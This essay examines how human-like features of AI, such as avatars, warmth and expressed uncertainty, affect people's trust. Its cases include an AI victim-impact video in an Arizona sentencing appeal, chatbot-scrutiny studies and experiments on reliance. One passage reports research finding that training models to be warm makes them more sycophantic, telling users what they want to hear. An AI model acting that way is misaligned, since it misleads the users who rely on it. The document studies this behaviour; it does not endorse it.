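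Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script. The avatar thanked the people who had come, told Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life, and said that it believed in forgiveness. The video also contained real footage of Pelkey, and the avatar called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge. She describes her goal as "to humanize Chris" in KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026).

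"I loved that AI," Lang said from the bench. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal opinion at length, he felt that the video was genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He also said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, although the family had asked for it.

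The defence asked for seven years and the prosecutors nine. Lang imposed ten and a half, the standard term for the offence. It was also the most he could impose, because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors.

### The appeal court's reasoning

Horcasitas filed his notice of appeal the same day, according to the docket of *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026). His lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, so the appeal judges reviewed it only for "fundamental error", which requires a defendant to show a serious error that harmed his case.

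The defendant argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that a lifelike recreation made invented statements seem authoritative and authentic. The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to the victim, her brother, and because it reflected what she believed he would have said and matched a statement he had written himself, which his brother read out in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, as Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports.

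On 30 September 2026, three judges ruled unanimously for Horcasitas on this point. They said no Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered as a victim's statement. The closest precedent they discussed was *State v. Rose*, in which the sentencing court saw photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the line without crossing it, but the judges held that "the AI video crossed that line". The photographs recorded a real event, whereas the video presented thoughts that Pelkey's sister had imagined for him.

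The judges objected mainly to the way the video attributed those thoughts to Pelkey. If Wales had told Lang that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, Lang would have heard a sister's opinion and could have allowed for her grief and her hopes. When the same opinion came from Pelkey's face and voice, it sounded like his testimony. The judges wrote that this "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. The avatar said at the start that it was made with AI, but it also called itself a true representation, and the judges concluded that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

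They found the real footage acceptable, but thought Lang's reliance on the AI video had harmed Horcasitas enough to make the sentencing fundamentally unfair. They conceded that the record didn't show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but said there was "no question it played a role". They upheld the manslaughter conviction, vacated the sentence of ten and a half years and sent the case back for resentencing.

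The headline of Gault's article attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but it comes from Horcasitas's argument. Brown and CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* both report that the court's ground was unreliability. This matters for other human-like systems because a calm avatar might be acceptable if emotion were the problem, but the court's reasoning would still apply to a calm avatar that attributed invented words to Pelkey.

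### Did the face and voice sway the judge?

This case is relevant to whether a realistic face and voice can change how an experienced judge treats a statement when he knows who wrote it. It is not evidence of how much people trust an AI's rulings, because no AI made a decision or wrote the words.

Lang's own remarks are the best evidence that human-like trappings can make people trust AI more than they should. He spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact about Pelkey, although the avatar had told him it was made with AI. Yet he also told the family that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", and "as you saw it" suggests he remembered that the view was theirs. Both remarks may have been sincere, because people can know that a likeness is artificial and still respond to it as if it were a person.

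His reason for believing the video is more worrying. He thought the forgiveness fitted what he had heard about Pelkey's character, but much of that came from the same family and friends. Pelkey's sister wrote the script, so its agreement with her relatives' memories is weak confirmation, because they may all share the same affectionate picture of Pelkey. The statement Pelkey had written himself was better evidence and could be presented without an avatar.

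The video's effect on the length of the sentence is harder to work out. A message of forgiveness should have shortened the sentence if it changed it at all, but Lang imposed a longer one than the prosecutors had asked for. The video may have made Pelkey's death feel like a greater loss, and this may have outweighed the message, or Lang might have imposed the same term without it. Wales told Gault that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, though the passage quoted in the opinion refers to it several times. The appeal judges didn't have to settle how the video affected the length of the sentence, because they were deciding whether the procedure was fair.

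Lawyers disagreed about whether the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect. Gary Marchant, a law professor who serves on an Arizona Supreme Court committee on AI, thought in 2025 that it did in this case, but that similar videos could be very prejudicial in others. His comments appear in ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. Wales compares the video to early photographs, which she says American courts took about 15 years and five landmark cases to accept.

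The new hearing will come close to providing the missing comparison, in which the judge hears the same statement without the avatar. Gault reports that Lang will preside again and that Wales is prepared to read the avatar's script aloud herself. But Lang has already seen the video, and he knows that a higher court faulted him for relying on it. If ten and a half years is still the maximum, the new sentence cannot be longer than the old one. A shorter sentence might reflect the avatar's absence, Lang's caution after the reversal or a second look at the case.

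A proper test would give many judges the same case file, with half watching the avatar and half watching Wales read the same script on video. If the standard deviation of the judges' sentences were about a year and a half, the researchers would need about 140 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-year difference between the groups. They should also ask the judges afterwards what Pelkey himself had said about forgiveness. More mistakes in the avatar group would show that the likeness had made it harder to tell his words from his sister's, even if both groups gave the same sentences.

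### How often people question chatbots

Most people meet human-like AI in chatbots rather than in court. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what users typed immediately after a chatbot's answer in two collections of English-language conversations. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people chose to publish, while WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations collected with users' consent.

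An AI model sorted the replies into four groups. Users were "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either. The fourth group contained replies that didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin call both checking and challenging "scrutiny".

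| Collection | Answers followed by a reply | Answers where scrutiny could be judged | Share scrutinised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 311,591 | 250,523 | 30.3% |
| WildChat | 177,692 | 118,121 | 25.2% |
| Both | 489,283 | 368,644 | 28.7% |

One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

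The 28.7% figure could overstate or understate how often people question what a chatbot tells them. It leaves out answers that got no reply, so it doesn't count someone who read an answer, believed it and left. If each of the 98,007 conversations had ended with one more checkable answer that the user silently accepted, the rate would fall to about 23%. But the records don't include web searches or clicks on sources, so people who checked an answer elsewhere and were satisfied count as accepting it.

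The study also didn't record whether the answers were right, so its rate of scrutiny doesn't show whether users over-relied on them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and users challenge or check 287. If they question answers without regard to accuracy, they will question about 29 of the wrong ones and accept the other 71. If they always spot the wrong ones, they will question all 100, along with 187 correct answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, which suggests that the first case may be closer to the truth.

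Chatbots in these conversations often referred to outside authorities without giving users a way to check them. Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A sample check suggested that about a third of the detected references were false alarms. Even after allowing for those, about 16 answers would refer to an authority for every one that included a web address. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved.

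Users scrutinised chatbot answers slightly more when the answers appealed to the authority of unnamed experts, after adjustment for topic, chatbot and answer length. This doesn't show that the appeals caused the extra scrutiny, because chatbots may mention experts mainly when they make the kind of factual claim that people like to question.

Users also scrutinized answers slightly more when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. After an uncertain answer, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users challenged uncertain answers less often, perhaps because they had less to dispute when the chatbot admitted doubt.

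A conversation's topic, the user's goal and how far the conversation had gone predicted the user's reaction better than which of these features the answer contained. Both were weak predictors, scoring 0.59 and 0.55 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%).

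These differences would make it risky to use such records to compare a warm chatbot with a plain one. If people used the warm chatbot for writing and the plain one for fixing software, they would question the plain one more even if its manner made no difference. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure warmth, names or other human-like features. A chatbot company could make a fairer comparison by randomly giving some users a warm version and others a plain one with the same facts, much as the truck-sharing platform varied how its voice chatbot spoke to drivers. It would also need to check a sample of the answers to learn whether users of the warm version had stopped questioning wrong answers.

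## Ways to bring trust into line with accuracy

If users of a warm chatbot stop questioning its wrong answers, the company could make the chatbot plainer, show how uncertain its answers are, or have users answer before they see its advice. Any of these might make people follow wrong advice less often. But if they also follow right advice less often, the company may only have lowered their trust. A few recent experiments report separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice.

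### Taking the warmth out

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. It also roughly doubled the odds when the chatbot was right, though that result is less certain. Removing the warmth should therefore roughly halve the odds of agreement in both cases.

Suppose someone follows the warm chatbot on 80% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. Removing the warmth would lower those figures to about 67% and 33%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, that change would do more harm than good.

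| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers no longer followed (per 100 questions) | Wrong answers no longer followed (per 100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 11 | 2 |

Even the last column overstates the benefit, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the neutral version were not significantly more accurate than people using the warm one (p = 0.35).

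Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, people whose self-rated knowledge of AI and chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly. When the chatbot was right, their accuracy was not significantly different. Teaching people how chatbots fail might therefore help more than changing the chatbot's tone, but the researchers only measured this knowledge and didn't teach it to anyone.

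A plainer chatbot can also be more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive assistant was neutral and did not tailor its arguments to the user. Emojis may have made the warm assistants seem less competent. Warmth alone had no significant effect after adjustment for differences in the length and readability of the assistants' answers. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), by contrast, warmth affected every rating the researchers collected, including trust and usefulness. A company that looked only at ratings could easily misjudge how much its plain version influences users.

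Some designers would also stop chatbots from saying "I". *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites evidence that first-person pronouns and emotional language make a chatbot's answers seem more credible and less risky. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. A ban on "I" would therefore remove a useful way of expressing doubt.

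Yazan and colleagues added warmth to finished answers, which is different from training a model to be warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. This happened even though the instructions for writing warmer answers said to preserve every factual detail. A company that avoids such training may get a more accurate chatbot, which is a benefit whether or not users' trust changes.

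### Showing how sure the system is

A system could also show people when to doubt it. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, four of which were correct. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

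| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| One score | 77% | 55% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays made people more accurate or significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made people follow the AI more often overall. People who saw the diagram opened fewer links and made fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt that the diagram was enough of a check.

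Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores were part of the problem, because AI models often report high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers wanted to show people what current methods produce, so they didn't select answers with good scores.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the effect of a better signal. The 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI chose one from a set of similar pieces. They then said whether they would accept the AI's choice, which was right 36% of the time. Most participants could not see which piece the AI had placed.

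| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt expressed only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

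With the original message, people couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones at all. A description of the piece helped them reject wrong choices without rejecting more of the right ones, because they could compare it with what the person had asked for.

The researchers knew the correct answers, which a real system doesn't, so they could limit expressions of doubt to wrong choices. When they based the doubt on the AI's own uncertainty instead, it did more harm than good, lowering acceptance of right choices by about 19 points and of wrong ones by only 7, compared with the description alone. On these puzzles, the AI's uncertainty identified its errors no better than chance. The participants judged recordings, so people working with a live AI might respond differently.

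Knowing that an answer is doubtful also doesn't help someone who can't find a better one. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed an AI more when it displayed high confidence than low confidence, but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. They also cite evidence that whether people accept an AI's advice depends more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. This fits the earlier finding that feedback teaches people how reliable an adviser is overall but does little to help them spot its next mistake.

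### Reminders, hidden answers and committing first

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, then saw the advice and answered again. One version ended with a reminder to verify the advice, another shaded uncertain words, and a third gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

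| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% |

Shading the words and hiding the answer made people follow wrong advice significantly less often. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice (p = 0.04).

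That result is encouraging, but the reminder did not significantly raise final accuracy, and its benefit did not reappear when the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The reminder was the same on every answer, so it could not show which advice was wrong and could only have helped by prompting people to check. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

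Hiding the answer worked less well in the jar task, where people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People also spent much longer on the advice.

All the participants in that study had to answer before they saw any advice, so it can't show whether answering first helps. Bo and colleagues think answering first reduces over-reliance, because people who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage with the question. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. Biswas and Lin note that cognitive forcing also takes more effort.

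Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In this small group, committing to a finding first seems to have lowered the radiologists' trust in the AI without making them better at judging when to trust it.

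A bank might still want its loan officers to record a decision before they see Clara's. Once it knows which borrowers repaid, it could compare the two sets of decisions to find out which were more accurate for each kind of application. If officers always see Clara's decision first, the bank can't learn what they would have decided alone.

### Strip the trappings or use them?

Lim (2026) argues in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* that treating AI systems as human hides their limits, and objects even to calling them teammates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls human-like language the most fundamental characteristic of language models that can contribute to over-reliance. The case for removing human-like trappings is that they don't indicate whether an answer is accurate. Clara's photograph looks the same whether her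 answer is right or wrong, so any extra trust it produces can't help an officer decide which answers to reject.

However, no appearance is neutral. A grey box also looks the same on every application, and it may make the system seem objective. A ban on human-like features would still let chatbots imitate experts with citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing. Names and photographs are the easiest features to ban, but in the experiments they had much less effect than conversational style.

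Other designers would use human-like trappings to overcome unwarranted distrust. They can cite the people judging hotel reviews, who too often ignored a system far more accurate than they were. Algorithmic offsetting applies similar reasoning to perceived fairness.

A human-like face would still persuade people to follow the system if its accuracy fell, whereas people who followed it because of its record would have a reason to stop when that record got worse. Human-like features can also make users angrier after a single failure, according to *Humanizing Machines*. A bank with an accurate system should first try showing officers its record, and add a face only if the record doesn't persuade them.

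A third proposal is to let a system's manner vary with its competence. Clara would then speak firmly about the applicants she judges accurately and hesitantly about the rest. Her manner would be evidence of how likely she is to be right, as a colleague's hesitation is, and the puzzle experiment shows that people can use such evidence when it is reliable.

Expressions of doubt that track a model's accuracy are hard to produce. Poelitz and colleagues tested three OpenAI models separately and estimated that, if each expressed doubt whenever its uncertainty was above its own median, it would flag 57% to 68% of its wrong choices but also 41% to 48% of its right ones. A bank could do better by using its own records. If Clara has been right about 90% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, she should sound less sure about the self-employed, regardless of the model's own measure of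 uncertainty. But a company that earns more when people follow its system has an incentive to make the system sound sure of everything, so somebody else would have to check that it sounds only as sure as its record justifies.

The same words can also mean different things to different people. *Humanizing Machines* gives the example of "maybe", which Americans hear as polite and Koreans as evasive. Users in Brazil and Japan seemed to react differently to human-like chatbots, though the comparisons were exploratory. A uniform rule about wording could therefore make trust match accuracy better in one country and worse in another.

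This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a particular tone, but a regulator could instead require a company to show that users of its human-like version are no worse at telling the AI's right decisions from its wrong ones than users of a plain version. The company could then choose different wording for Seoul and Chicago and test both.

### Whether only a human can judge

Some lawyers object to a human-looking AI judge because they think its appearance suggests it can offer something only a person can. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts that AI can summarise large volumes of material but thinks it should never take over judging from humans, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's view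 that good judging requires some inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law.

The Australian chief justice Peter Quinlan worries that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman" (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*). On this view, an avatar that tells a defendant it understands her suffering misleads her even if it gives her the right sentence.

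*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises Zoe McCallum's argument that an AI knows the law completely and doesn't let the time of day affect its judgment. Downes agrees that humans are far more biased, but argues that they can sense countless differences between people that they can't name or explain. Downes calls AI systems "toys" compared with the human brain.

If Downes is right about what human judges sense, they should be better than a machine at some decisions, such as predicting which defendants will return for trial. But someone might instead hold that a defendant is entitled to answer to another person, even one who makes more mistakes. Comparing accuracy can't settle whether that view is right. Anyone who holds it should object to an AI judge with or without a face, though a face makes it easier to forget that the judge isn't a person.

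### Trust in systems that are improving

The right amount of trust also changes as systems improve. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

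In at least 47 of every 100 hard cases, the AI must have been right where a typical physician was wrong. The people Berger and colleagues studied adopted an AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements in which it was right. If physicians switched as rarely, at least 31 of those 47 patients would keep a wrong diagnosis.

Several experiments on reducing reliance used an AI that was right half the time or less. That makes it easier to count responses to wrong advice, but it also makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system like Microsoft's. A warning that improved decisions in 2024 could make them worse in 2026 if the system has become much more accurate and users can't tell when it is wrong. Hospitals and banks would need to repeat their tests whenever they replace the model.

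This doesn't mean physicians should accept whatever the AI says. It was still wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases, and its record on simulated cases may not carry over to real patients. And if a hospital trusted the AI because of its reassuring voice, that reason would remain even if a later version performed worse.

### Disclosure and the law

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. Clara could meet it by introducing herself as the bank's AI assistant, while keeping her face, name and warm voice.

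China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to a photo caption in Lim's article. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required providers to tell users clearly that they were not talking to a person, to remind them if they seemed to be growing dependent, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions mainly address emotional dependence. The draft probably would not have covered a system that only announced loan decisions in a pleasant voice.

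Disclosing that an adviser is an AI keeps people from mistaking it for a person, but it need not stop them from following wrong advice. Participants in many of the experiments already knew that the advice came from an AI. Bo and colleagues told participants that it came from ChatGPT, and those who saw the plain version still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with access to AI advice said they didn't know the answer about 16 percentage points less often than people without it, even though they became less accurate.

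These results show that knowing an adviser is an AI isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, though disclosure may still have some effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to tell only some participants that they were dealing with an AI and compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice. The earlier comparisons of human and machine advisers give little reason to expect a large improvement. Since Chevrier and colleagues found that people followed poor advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human, disclosure could sometimes make over-reliance worse.

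An "AI" label is the same on right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. It could correct the overall level of trust, but only if people know how accurate that kind of AI is. Someone who thinks machines don't make mistakes will find the label reassuring.

Other parts of the EU Act address over-reliance more directly. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use and design it so that its overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Awareness may not be enough for Clara's loan officers, since people who saw the reminder to verify in the experiment by Bo and colleagues still followed 44% of the wrong advice.
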